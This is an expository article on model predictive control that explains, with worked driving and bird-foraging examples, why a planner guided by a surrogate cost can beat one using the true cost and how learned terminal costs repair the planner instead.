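# When a different cost function beats the true one in receding-horizon planning

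## Receding-horizon planning and the two jobs of a cost function

Receding-horizon planning is a control method in which a computer plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step of the plan, and then plans again from the resulting situation. The planner compares possible plans using a cost function, a formula that assigns a number to each situation and action, with lower numbers for better ones. A cost function that states exactly what the designer wants minimised often works well, but a planner using it can incur more of that cost than the same planner would using a different function. *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with simulated cars. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) had already found the same pattern in a simulated bird looking for worms.

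### The planning loop

Control engineers call the method model predictive control, or MPC. It emerged in chemical engineering in the 1970s. Chemical processes change slowly, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, so the computers of the day had time to solve an optimisation problem between adjustments. Robots now solve such problems tens or hundreds of times a second.

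Take a car on a motorway, coming up behind a slow lorry, with a planner that looks five seconds ahead in steps of one second. The loop runs like this:

1. Observe: measure the car's position and speed, and the lorry's.
2. Optimise: predict where different sequences of five commands (steering and pedals) would take the car, and pick the sequence with the lowest total predicted cost.
3. Execute the first command.
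4. Throw the other four away, measure again, and plan the next five seconds from the new position.

Discarding four fifths of every plan lets the controller respond to new information. If the lorry brakes, the next plan starts from a measurement that reflects the braking. Lee (2026) notes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the method is feedback even though each plan is a fixed sequence, because each new measurement changes the problem the planner solves next. The plan's length and how often the controller revises it are separate settings. In Lee's example, a controller for the MIT Humanoid, a walking robot, revises a 32-step plan about 90 times a second.

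The *plan* is the sequence that the planner predicts at one moment, and the *rollout* is what happens when the car acts and replans at every step. After fifteen seconds of driving, the car has made fifteen plans, and the rollout consists of the first second of each, so it may not resemble any of them. For example, a car could plan every second to pull out two seconds later, and so stay behind the lorry forever.

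### States, costs and values

The *state*, written $x_t$, describes the situation at step $t$. Bertsekas (2017), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, defines it as a summary of whatever past information still matters for later decisions; for the car, that means mostly positions and speeds. The *action* $u_t$ is the command at step $t$. The *dynamics* $f$ turn one state into the next:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t),$$

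where $w_t$ stands for chance, such as a gust of wind or another driver's decision to change lanes.

The *stage cost* $C(x_t, u_t)$ is the charge for a single step. A designer of driving software might charge a little for straying from the middle of the lane or dropping below the target speed, and a great deal for hitting something. The task lasts $T$ steps, the *task horizon*, and the total cost is the sum of the charges along the way. (Work in reinforcement learning usually counts *reward*, which is cost with the sign reversed, and maximises it.)

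A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the system might reach. The *value function* $V_t(x)$ is the lowest expected total cost that any policy can achieve from state $x$ at step $t$ until the end of the task. Nothing remains to pay after the last step, so $V_T(x) = 0$, and the earlier values follow from the Bellman equation:

$$V_t(x) = \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, C(x,u) + V_{t+1}\big(f(x,u,w_t)\big) \big].$$

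In words, the least cost from here on is the cost of the best action now plus the least cost from wherever that action leads, averaged over chance ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average). *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) gives the version for tasks with no fixed end, where the value depends only on the state and a discount factor may shrink later costs.

Anyone who had $V$ could plan one step at a time, choosing the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and value of the next state. But $V$ is hard to compute. Exact methods scale badly when the state has many dimensions or varies continuously, as Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*. As a compromise, MPC plans explicitly over $K$ steps, the *planning horizon*, and puts a *terminal cost* $\Phi$ on the last predicted state to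 stand for everything after it. The ideal terminal cost is the value function $V$, but engineers have to use approximations, and with a long horizon they often set $\Phi$ to zero. Bertsekas describes much the same design in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which runs a long search through possible moves and then uses a neural network to score the position at the end of each line.

An exercise in Lee's notes shows how much the terminal cost can matter. The state is a single number that follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the action, and the goal is to keep $x$ near zero. A planner that looks one step ahead minimizes the sum of an action cost $r u_t^2$ and a terminal cost $s x_{t+1}^2$. The best action is $u_t = -asx_t/(r+s)$, which makes the next state $arx_t/(r+s)$. With $a = 1.2$ and $r = s = 1$, the state shrinks to 0.6 of its size at every step. With $s = 0$, the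 best action is to do nothing, and $x$ grows by a fifth at every step.

### What the planner adds up and what the designer adds up

At each real step $t$, the planner chooses the actions $u_t, \dots, u_{t+K-1}$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} C(\hat{x}_{t+i}, u_{t+i}) + \Phi(\hat{x}_{t+K}) \right], \qquad \hat{x}_{t+i+1} = \hat{f}(\hat{x}_{t+i}, u_{t+i}, w_{t+i}), \quad \hat{x}_t = x_t.$$

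The hats mark predictions: $\hat{f}$ is the planner's model of the dynamics and $\hat{x}$ a state computed with it. Many controllers simplify further and predict one future without any chance in it. The designer cares about a different sum,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C(x_t, u_t^{\mathrm{MPC}}) \right], \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t^{\mathrm{MPC}}, w_t),$$

where $u_t^{\mathrm{MPC}}$ is the first action of the plan made at step $t$. The first formula prices a plan and the second prices the rollout. The same $C$ stands in both.

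The most visible difference is length. In Jain and colleagues' driving simulations, the planner looked 5 steps ahead while the task ran for 15 or 20. The planner's sum includes what happens after step $K$ only through $\Phi$, if at all, and the resulting error is called *myopia*. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car heading for an obstacle at speed. If the car needs more distance to brake than the horizon covers, the plan contains no collision at first, so there is no reason to brake. By the time a collision appears in the plan, the car can no longer stop.

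The dynamics also differ, because the plan follows $\hat{f}$ while the rollout follows $f$. The difference between the two is *model error*. Replanning helps because each new plan starts from a measured state rather than the last prediction, but it does not remove an error that recurs in every plan. If the model omits a crosswind, for example, the planner predicts a straight path each time and corrects only for drift that has already happened.

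The two sums also differ because the designer's includes replanning and the planner's does not. Jain and colleagues observe that MPC plans as though the car will carry out the entire sequence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same feature, saying that the planner fixes its future actions without knowing what the future states will be. In the rollout, however, the planner chooses each later action after a new observation.

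Mathematically, it is a question of whether one takes the minimum before or after averaging over chance. For any cost $c(u,w)$ that depends on an action and a chance event,

$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\min_u c(u,w)\Big] \;\le\; \min_u \mathbb{E}_w\big[c(u,w)\big].$$

The left side is the expected cost of choosing after seeing what happens, and the right side is the expected cost of choosing beforehand. Suppose the lorry ahead is about to move into the left or the right lane, with even odds, and ending up behind it costs 10 while a clear lane costs nothing. A plan that must commit to a lane now has an expected cost of 5 either way. A driver who waits a moment and takes the free lane has a cost of 0. The car's controller will replan after the lorry has moved, but its sum still includes 5 for that part of the journey, and this overestimate can change the choice it makes now.

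The possible size of this gap depends on how much information later actions can respond to. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) gives an upper bound on how much feedback can reduce the cost relative to the best fixed plan, and the bound rises with the mutual information between actions and states. If the system is deterministic and the model is exact, the gap is zero because the planner can predict every later observation. Systems with unknown parameters are at the other extreme. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) showed in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* that the optimal policy for such systems takes account in advance of what later measurements will reveal, and may probe the system just to learn about it. A planner that leaves future observations out of its sum assigns no value to this kind of probing.

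### Evaluating behaviour and guiding the planner

The cost function does a different job in each of the two sums. In the designer's sum, it *evaluates* behaviour that actually occurred. In the planner's sum, it *guides* behaviour by ranking predicted futures, which determines the next action. The evaluating cost follows from what the designer wants, so changing it changes the aim. The designer is free to choose the guiding cost, and the only test of that choice is how the resulting rollout scores on the evaluating cost.

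Sorg and colleagues call the two functions the objective reward and the internal reward, and they point out that almost everyone assumes without argument that these should be the same. In a companion paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue that because planning converts a reward function into behaviour, the numbers in that function are in effect policy parameters and can be tuned like any others. Control engineers have not been quite so strict about using one function for both jobs. Reiter and colleagues give the controller's stage cost its own symbol, and they say that it commonly matches the cost of the task but can be replaced with something easier to optimise.

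The *true cost* is the function that evaluates the rollout. A *surrogate cost* is a different function that guides the planner, chosen in the hope of a lower true cost in the rollout. Jain and colleagues treat the search for a good surrogate as an optimisation problem in its own right. A designer who forgot to penalise collisions would have specified the true cost incorrectly and could fix it by correcting the formula. Here, the true cost is assumed to have every trade-off right, but the car may still drive badly when the planner uses it.

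### When the two sums agree

Suppose the plan runs exactly to the end of the task, $\hat{f}$ equals $f$, and the planner chooses a policy for the later steps instead of a fixed sequence, so that each later action can depend on the observations. (If the sensors do not reveal the whole state, $x$ has to stand for the information gathered so far.) The planner's sum at the first step is then the designer's sum, and its minimum is $V_0(x_0)$. Replanning does no harm, because by the Bellman equation the best policy already includes the best way to continue from the next state. Since $V_0(x_0)$ is the minimum over all policies, including any that another cost function might produce, a surrogate can match that result but never improve on it. Any advantage a surrogate shows must therefore come from a limitation of the planner.

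Besides the short horizon, the inexact model and the uncounted replanning, Jain and colleagues note that the planner may fail to find the minimum, a limit that does not appear in the sums. Their planner starts from a rough plan and makes small changes that lower its cost. This search can stop at a plan that is better than all its neighbours but still far from the best.

The damage is not always large. According to Gammelli and colleagues, a controller with a well-chosen horizon, terminal cost and constraints often performs almost as well as the optimal one. Sorg and colleagues conjectured, in line with the argument above, that a different reward gives an unbounded agent no advantage. In their example of a bird searching for worms, the advantage appears and disappears as the look-ahead grows. The bird lives on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors in a row, with a worm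 at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten, and from the worst starting square the bird needs a look-ahead of 8 steps to reach any reward. The alternative reward adds a bonus for actions that the bird has not tried recently in its current square.

With no look-ahead, the bird moved at random under either reward. With a look-ahead of 8 or more, the designer's reward, which was only for eating worms, produced optimal behaviour. At the depths in between, the bird ate more worms under the alternative reward than under the designer's.

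## How the correct cost can lose: three worked examples

The bird's only limitation was its short look-ahead, but even nine squares allow too many routes to add up by hand, so the three examples below are smaller. They are invented and use round numbers, so they show how the correct cost can lose, but not how often or by how much it loses on a real road. In each example, the planner finds the exact minimum of the sum it works with.

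### A slow truck and a two-step plan

A car is behind a slow truck. Each step behind the truck costs 1 for lost time. Changing lanes takes one step, which costs 3 instead of 1, and every step after that costs 0 because the road is clear. The task lasts $T = 15$ steps, so the car should change lanes immediately, for a total cost of 3 instead of 15.

The planner looks $K = 2$ steps ahead, with an exact model and no terminal cost. Staying for both steps costs 2, changing now costs 3, and waiting one step before changing costs 4, so the planner stays. One step later the car is still behind the truck and the costs are the same, so it stays again, and the rollout costs 15.

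Now suppose the same planner uses a surrogate that assigns a cost of 2 to each step behind the truck and leaves the lane change at 3. Staying costs 4, waiting and then changing costs 5, and changing now costs 3, so the car pulls out at the first step. The true cost of that rollout is 3.

The planner's sum lacks a terminal cost, ideally $V(x_{t+2})$. This term is 3 for a car still behind the truck with at least three steps to go, because the lowest-cost continuation is to change lane then. On a clear road it is 0. Adding it would raise the cost of staying from 2 to 5 and leave the cost of changing at 3, so the planner would change lane at once. The surrogate adds 2 to the cost of staying instead of 3. That amount is wrong, but it is enough to reverse the order of the plans, and the planner uses only the order. Any cost of staying above 1.5 per step would have worked equally well.

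Jain and colleagues simulated nearly the same situation. Their car started behind a slower one, and by the true cost it should have changed lanes. But the five-step plan included the cost of driving close to the lane line and left out most of the gain in speed, so the car slowed down and stayed in its lane when it planned with the true cost. The same planner changed lanes when it used the surrogate.

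The surrogate in the truck example treats two steps behind a truck as a sign of many more to come. That is a guess, and it can be wrong. Suppose that the truck turns off after $r$ steps, with $r$ equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, and that the planner correctly predicts where the truck will be during the next two steps but knows nothing beyond them. The true cost of the rollout is then:

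| Steps until the truck leaves ($r$) | Planner with true cost | Planner with surrogate | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 3.50 | 2.67 | 2.50 |

With $r = 1$, both planners predict that the truck is about to leave, and both wait. With $r = 2$, the surrogate again compares 4 with 3 and changes lane, although waiting would have cost only 2. Adjusting the charge does not help, because a two-step plan includes the same two charges whether the truck leaves after two steps or after six. The two cases differ only in the state at the end of the plan, where this planner charges nothing.

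If $p_r$ is the probability that the truck leaves after $r$ steps, the surrogate's average advantage is

$$\sum_{r>3} p_r\,(r-3) \;-\; p_2 .$$

With six equally likely values, that comes to $(1+2+3)/6 - 1/6 = 0.83$, which is the difference between the first two means in the table. It could be negative on a road where most trucks turned off after two steps.

The truck planner never plans to change lane, but a planner can also plan the right move and put it off forever. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues, 2022) discusses an example from earlier work with three positions: −1, 0 and 1. Waiting at −1 costs 1 a step, and moving from −1 to 0 also costs 1. Moving from 0 to 1 is free, and moving back costs 1.5. The best long-run behaviour is to shuttle between 0 and 1, at an average cost of 0.75 a step.

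The system starts at −1 with a horizon of three steps. Going at once costs 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5. Waiting one step and then going costs 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, because the plan ends before the cost of 1.5 is incurred. So the planner waits, and because the comparison is the same at every step, it waits for ever at a cost of 1 per step. This happens at every odd horizon of three or more. Schwenkel and colleagues propose a surrogate that multiplies the costs in the plan by linearly decreasing weights, here 1, 2/3 and 1/3. With these weights, going at once costs 1.5 and waiting costs 1.67, so the system moves. Under the surrogate, it moves at every horizon.

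They concede that such examples are rather artificial, but they found the same trap in a simulated oscillator. With the true cost, the planner stayed at a bad starting point at horizons of 15, 21, 27 and so on. With the falling weights, it reached the best long-run performance at every horizon of 15 or more.

A learned controller can postpone reaching the goal in much the same way. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to plan five blocks of actions at a time for simulated tasks such as pushing a T-shaped object onto a target. The original objective was to reach the goal by the end of the fifth block. When the controller carried out all five blocks before replanning, it succeeded in 88% of 50 episodes. When it replanned after every block, which should help, it succeeded in only 52%, because each new plan moved the deadline back. Giving it four times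 as many steps made no difference. The new objective was to reach the goal at the moment it had occurred in the recorded data, and success with replanning after every block rose to 94%.

Both objectives are guiding costs and neither is the success criterion, so this is not strictly a case of a true cost losing to a surrogate. It is still good evidence for the mechanism, because the starts and goals were identical, 42 points is a large gap even with 50 episodes, and Bansal and colleagues could identify the cause. For a goal one block away, the old objective gave the same score, 0.0140, to a plan that arrived at once and stayed as to one that approached gradually over all five blocks.

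### A wind missing from the model

Let $x$ be a car's distance from the middle of its lane and $u$ a sideways correction. A steady wind pushes the car by 1 at every step, so the real dynamics are

$$x' = x + u + 1,$$

where $x'$ is the next position. The planner's model leaves out the 1. The true cost of a step is $x'^2 + u^2$, a charge for being off-centre after the step plus a charge for steering. The planner looks one step ahead. (The charge has to fall on the next position, because without it a one-step planner would do nothing, as in Lee's exercise.)

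The planner believes that it is minimising the true cost, but with its model the sum is $(x+u)^2 + u^2$. The minimum is at $u = -x/2$. In the real wind this correction takes the car to

$$x' = \tfrac{x}{2} + 1 .$$

From the middle of the lane, the car drifts to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at $x = 2$ with $u = -1$. Its cost there is $4 + 1 = 5$ per step. Under each plan, the car should move to $x = 1$, at a cost of 2, but the wind pushes it back to 2 each time.

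A surrogate of $(x'+2)^2 + u^2$ tells the planner to aim for a point 2 to the windward side. With the faulty model the best correction is now $u = -x/2 - 1$, and the real car goes to

$$x' = \tfrac{x}{2} .$$

From any initial state, the car's distance from the middle halves at every step, and the car settles at $x = 0$ with $u = -1$, at a cost of 1 per step. No controller can achieve a lower average cost in the long run, because $u$ has to average −1 to keep the car from blowing away, and the average of $u^2$ is then at least 1.

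The planner omits the wind's 1 from the square, so it computes a step's cost as $(x+u)^2$ when the designer's cost is $(x+u+1)^2$. A surrogate with an offset of 1 reproduces the designer's cost for the step exactly, so the planner behaves as though its model were correct. But the car then settles at $x = 1$, at a cost of 2 a step. In general, an offset of $c$ leads the car to $x = 2 - c$, at a cost of $(2-c)^2 + 1$ a step, which is lowest at $c = 2$.

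The surrogate compensates for two faults. Correcting for the wind lowers the cost from 5 to 2, and correcting for myopia lowers it further to 1. Suppose the car is at $x = 1$ and the planner's model includes the wind. Reaching the middle requires $u = -2$, which raises the cost of that step from 2 to 4 but lowers the cost of every later step by 1. A one-step plan counts the extra 2 and none of the later reductions, so the planner stays at $x = 1$. The surrogate's second unit of offset makes the car move to the middle anyway. A planner with the wrong model and a suitable cost can therefore beat one with the right model and the true cost, if the second planner has some other limitation.

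The planner with the true cost can be ahead at first. From any given position, both planners incur the same true cost on the next step, $(x/2)^2 + (x/2+1)^2$, and they differ only in where they leave the car. If the car starts far to windward, at $x = -10$, the wind helps bring it back, and the planner with the true cost reaches the middle sooner. After five steps its total true cost is 51.2, compared with 52.2 for the surrogate. After six steps the surrogate has the lower total, 53.0 compared with 55.1, and the gap widens from then on.

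Control engineers call the steady error in this example *offset*, and they usually remedy it by adding a disturbance to the model and estimating it from measurements. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) presents the standard version. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) adds that the targets for the position and the correction must also be consistent with each other, since otherwise the controller trades one off against the other and an offset remains. The true cost here has inconsistent targets because it pulls both $x$ and $u$ towards zero, but holding $x = 0$ in this wind requires $u = -1$.

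A designer who followed this advice would change both the model and the cost, adding the estimated wind to the model and penalising $(u+1)^2$ instead of $u^2$. The planner would then minimise $(x+u+1)^2 + (u+1)^2$, and the best correction is $u = -x/2 - 1$, the same as the surrogate's. The two controllers behave identically while the wind stays the same, but only the one with an estimator would adjust if the wind changed.

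### A car that may take either lane

In the last example, the task lasts two steps, and the planner looks two steps ahead with an exact model, including the probabilities. A slow car ahead is about to move into the left or the right lane, each with probability one half. One step further on, a traffic island divides the road, so every car must be in one lane or the other by then and cannot switch. Each step spent behind the slow car costs 5.

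The planner can commit to a lane now, which has an expected cost of $\tfrac12 \times 10 = 5$ because half the time it will spend both steps behind the slow car. It can straddle the line for one step, which costs 1, and then take a lane. Or it can slow down at once, which costs 3 and leaves a large enough gap that the other car's choice no longer matters.

Straddling is the best course, with a total cost of 1, because after one step the slow car has moved and the free lane is visible. But the plan is a fixed sequence, so the planner has to choose the second lane in advance. Half the time that choice is wrong and leads to a step behind the slow car, so the planner calculates the cost of straddling as $1 + \tfrac12 \times 5 = 3.5$, and slowing appears to have a lower cost.

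| First action | Price in the plan, true cost | Price in the plan, surrogate | Expected true cost of the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to a lane | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Straddle the line | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Slow down | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The surrogate in the table differs from the true cost only in assigning slowing a cost of 4 instead of 3, which makes straddling the lowest-cost plan. The car straddles, sees which lane is free, replans, and takes that lane. The rollout costs 1, compared with 3 when the car plans with the true cost.

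Here the missing term is the gap between the two sides of the previous section's inequality. The second step costs 0 if the planner chooses after seeing the slow car move and 2.5 if it chooses beforehand, and the planner's sum uses 2.5. To correct the total for straddling, a surrogate would have to give straddling a cost of $-1.5$, so that $-1.5 + 2.5$ gave the right total of 1. The surrogate in the table leaves that total wrong and instead raises the cost of the competing plan, slowing, for which any value above 3.5 would work.

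The surrogate doesn't account for observations or the other driver, so it works only where the observation arrives in time. Suppose the driver of the slow car shows their choice before the island with probability $q$, and otherwise moves at the last moment. Straddling then costs $1 + 2.5(1-q)$ on average, which is less than 3 if $q$ is above one fifth. If the driver never showed the choice in time, the plan's cost estimate of 3.5 would be correct, and using the surrogate would add 0.5 to the cost.

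Jain and colleagues tested a version of this in simulation, with the planner's car behind a slow car and both between two lanes. With the true cost, the planner's car slowed down and picked a lane arbitrarily, while with the surrogate it kept its speed and took the free lane once the other car had moved over. It drove as if it were following the plan "go left if the other car goes right", although the planner still couldn't represent conditional plans.

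*Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) analyses a harder case, a left turn across oncoming traffic. The oncoming driver may or may not give way. The best fixed plan is to wait outside the junction until the other car has passed. A better policy is to edge into the junction, see whether the driver yields, and then turn or wait. At the traffic island the car gets the information whatever it does, but at the junction it has to move in to get it. A fixed plan therefore misses the value of seeking the information as well as the value of acting on it. Rhinehart and colleagues built a set of simulated driving tasks around situations like this one and found that planners with fixed sequences failed on them. Since they chose the tasks for this feature, the result shows that the fault can make a planner fail, but not how common that is. *SACBP* (2020) points out that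 receding-horizon methods, which ignore later feedback when they plan, have nevertheless done well at hard tasks such as flying quadrotors and driving fast on dirt.

A planner can also evaluate straddling correctly with the true cost if it prepares a separate continuation for each thing the other car might do. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) describes such a planner, whose continuations share their first steps and then branch. The designer has to assume a time by which the other driver's intention will be clear, and if that time is too early, the car may commit to the wrong branch. The surrogate's penalty of 4 for slowing down depends on the same assumption.

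## The case for keeping the true cost and repairing the planner

In each of the three examples, the surrogate made up for something the planner's sum left out: the time lost behind the truck, the wind, or the freedom to pick a lane later. The alternative is to keep the designer's stage cost and add the missing item to the planner. In theory, using the value function $V$ as the terminal cost corrects myopia exactly.

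### Why one step can be enough

Suppose the system involves no chance and the planner's model is exact. The Bellman equation then reads

$$V_t(x_t) = \min_{u_t}\big[\,C(x_t,u_t) + V_{t+1}(x_{t+1})\big].$$

The same equation gives $V_{t+1}$ in terms of $V_{t+2}$. Substituting it in turns one step of planning into two, and after $K-1$ substitutions

$$V_t(x_t) = \min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+K-1}}\Big[\,\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} C(x_{t+i},u_{t+i}) + V_{t+K}(x_{t+K})\Big].$$

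The right-hand side is the planner's sum with $\Phi = V_{t+K}$, so the first action of the planner's best plan is optimal. This holds at every replanning, so the rollout's total cost is $V_0(x_0)$, the lowest any policy can achieve. The argument holds for any $K$. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, give the same result for tasks without a fixed end. They add that any discount factor must be the same in the stage costs, the terminal cost and the value function.

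In the slow-truck example, a car with $n$ steps left can stay behind the truck at a cost of $n$ or change lane at a cost of 3, so $V$ is the smaller of $n$ and 3. On the clear road, $V$ is 0. At the start, staying costs $1+3=4$ in a one-step plan and $10+3=13$ in a ten-step plan, while changing lane immediately costs 3 in either, so both planners pull out immediately. If the car catches up with the truck only two steps before the end, staying costs $1+1=2$ in a one-step plan and changing lane costs 3, so the car rightly stays. The surrogate with a cost of 2 per step would make the car change lane there, at a true cost of 3.

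The repair also works for the truck that turns off after one to six steps, where the surrogate averaged 2.67 and the optimum was 2.50. If the truck has gone by the end of the two-step plan, $V$ is 0. If it is still there, it is equally likely to stay for one, two, three or four more steps. The best responses cost 1, 2, 3 and 3, so $V$ is their average, 2.25. The planner now waits when the truck is about to leave and changes lane otherwise, which is optimal in all six cases. A rough estimate of $V$ would also work, since any terminal cost above 1 for a truck still in the way leads to the same decisions.

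When outcomes are random, the result holds exactly only for one-step plans. The Bellman equation lets each later action depend on what has happened by then, but a fixed sequence does not, so the substitution fails from the second step on. A one-step plan has no later actions. In the traffic-island example, the two-step planner with the true cost slowed down, for a cost of 3. Adding a terminal cost would not change this, because the plan already covers the whole task. A one-step planner with $V$ as its terminal cost compares $1+0$ for straddling, $3+0$ for slowing and $2.5+2.5$ for committing, so it straddles. The shorter plan is better here because it fixes fewer actions in advance. In the left-turn example, the same planner would edge into the junction if that were the best policy, because $V$ includes the benefit of what the car will learn.

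### How much an error in the terminal cost matters

Nobody has the exact $V$ for a real road, so the case for this repair depends on what happens with an approximation. Suppose $\Phi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V$ at every state, the model is exact and there is no chance. The planner may overrate the best plan's final state by $\varepsilon$ in cost and underrate another's by $\varepsilon$, so the plan it picks can be worse than the best by up to $2\varepsilon$. It can make that mistake at every replanning until its plans reach the end of the task, after which no terminal cost is involved. Adding up the mistakes gives

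$$\text{cost of the rollout} \;\le\; V_0(x_0) + 2(T-K)\,\varepsilon .$$

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) derives the one-step version, a loss of at most $2N\varepsilon$ over $N$ steps. This worst-case bound is often far above the actual loss. With no terminal cost, the truck planner has $\varepsilon = 3$, $T=15$ and $K=2$, so the bound is 78, but its actual loss is 12. One reason for the gap is that the terminal cost affects the planner's choice only through differences between final states. Adding 1.5 to the terminal cost of every state changes no decision but halves both $\varepsilon$ and the bound.

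In a task with a discount factor $\gamma$ and no fixed end, the planner multiplies the terminal cost by $\gamma^K$, and its error shrinks with it. The same argument then gives a loss of at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^K\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $K=1$ this is the textbook bound $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) quotes. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound falls from 38 at one step to 31 at five, 14 at twenty and 3 at fifty.

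Bertsekas explains the benefit of a longer plan by noting that a plan of $K$ steps is equivalent to a one-step plan whose terminal cost comes from planning the other $K-1$ steps. Each extra step therefore replaces part of the approximate terminal cost with a calculation. According to Hamze and colleagues, Bertsekas also showed that acting on such a plan amounts to one step of Newton's method on the Bellman equation. Newton's method roughly squares a small error at each step, so a fair approximation of $V$ can produce a policy much closer to optimal than the approximation is to $V$.

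Without a good terminal cost, lengthening the plan is a less dependable repair. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) describes a case where it works: a battery operator with perfect forecasts earns more as the horizon grows, up to a length beyond which extra look-ahead neither helps nor hurts. But in the three-position system of Schwenkel and colleagues, a planner with an exact model and a long horizon could still wait for ever, because the end of the plan moved one step later with each new plan. With $V$ as the terminal cost, the end of the plan has no special importance, and each new plan can continue the last.

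### Where terminal costs come from

Control engineers have a classical recipe that does not need $V$ itself. They choose a terminal cost $\Phi$, a set of safe final states and a simple backup controller $\kappa$ that keeps the system inside that set. Every state in the set has to satisfy

$$\Phi\big(f(x,\kappa(x))\big) \;\le\; \Phi(x) - C(x,\kappa(x)),$$

which means that one step under the backup controller lowers the terminal cost by at least what the step costs. If the planner has a plan that ends in the set, it can always build the next one by dropping the first action and adding a backup action at the end. By the inequality, the new plan's total is lower than the old one's by at least the cost of the step just taken. When the stage cost is positive everywhere except at the target, the totals can keep falling only if the system approaches the target, so engineers can prove stability before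 they switch the controller on. In Lee's exercise with $a=1.2$, the terminal cost $x^2$ passes this test. The action $-0.6x$ costs $0.36x^2$ and lowers the terminal cost by $0.64x^2$.

The recipe fails in traffic, as Hamze and colleagues point out, because no backup controller can keep a truck in a safe set that other drivers are free to enter. They learned the terminal cost instead, by training a neural network to estimate the cost still to come from each situation. The training used a simulated heavy truck on a three-lane motorway, with the planner's stage cost (sign reversed) as the reward. The planner then used this estimate at the end of plans with steps of 0.4 seconds. Its stage cost stayed the same throughout, so the experiment directly tests the repair.

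With no terminal cost, the one-step planner crashed in 86 of 100 test episodes. It held its target speed until it calculated too high a cost for braking, then changed lane without accounting for the slow vehicle in the next lane. With the learned terminal cost, it never crashed. The best result with the learned terminal cost was a cost of 329 per step, using a three-step plan. The best planner without a terminal cost planned five steps ahead and had a cost of 754 per step.

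The 86 crashes are beyond dispute, but the comparison of 329 with 754 is weaker because costs varied so much between episodes that the gap is less than two standard errors. When Hamze and colleagues removed the sensor noise, the learned terminal cost did best with two steps, at a cost of 257, compared with 1,015 for three steps. The shorter plan also took longer to compute, at 92 milliseconds compared with 18 for the five-step plan without a terminal cost, because the planner had to evaluate the network at every possible final state.

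They also tried estimating the later cost by simulating a simple driver for another 10 or 20 steps beyond the plan. With one-step plans, this left 39 and 43 crashes in 100 episodes, respectively. With plans of two to five steps, the 10-step simulations led to 4 crashes in 400 episodes and the 20-step ones to 13. In these simulations, all other vehicles stayed in their lanes, but vehicles in the test environment could change lanes, so longer simulations drifted further from the actual test traffic.

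Another option is to restrict the approximation to convex functions, which have no local minima other than the global one. Engineers can compute the value at a sample of states and interpolate between them, or train a neural network whose structure forces its output to be convex. If the model is linear and the stage cost is also convex, the planner can look just one step ahead and is guaranteed to find the minimum, which also prevents the search from stopping too early. The approximation has to be accurate near the state where the system should settle, and it has to reflect which states make the constraints impossible to satisfy.

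A terminal cost chosen for convenience can fail badly even when every prediction is right. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner on simulated robot-arm tasks. The planner looked five steps ahead and scored plans by how close they came to a target. With the simulator as its model, which made its predictions perfect, it succeeded 92% of the time when targets were five steps away and 41% when they were twenty steps away. With a learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so almost none of the shortfall at that distance came from prediction error. Distance is a poor estimate of remaining cost because a robot may have to move away from a target first, for example to get its gripper into position.

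In a second set of tests, in which the learned model had to complete whole tasks, lengthening the plan from five steps to thirty raised success from 30% to 52%. Part of that gain came from using six times as much computation, but the longer plan still reached 47% with equal computation. Giving the five-step planner intermediate targets five steps apart raised success to 76%. These targets came from an expert's run of the same episode, so the result shows how well a short plan can work with good guidance about what lies beyond it, but not where that guidance would come from.

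### What the designer gains

The first advantage is that the stage cost still describes what the designer wants. Someone reading the truck planner's code can see that a step behind the truck costs 1 and a lane change costs 3, and can argue about those numbers. Under the surrogate, the step costs 2, and the reader has to know the horizon to understand why. The terminal cost can be explained without the horizon because, unlike the surrogate's numbers, it has a correct value, determined by the true cost and the dynamics. An engineer can therefore check it without running the planner, by computing both sides of the Bellman equation at a sample of states and seeing how far they differ.

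The second advantage of keeping the true cost is that the stability proof and error bounds above apply to the cost the designer cares about. An engineer can prove that a controller is stable under a surrogate, but that proof does not directly establish anything about the true cost of the rollout.

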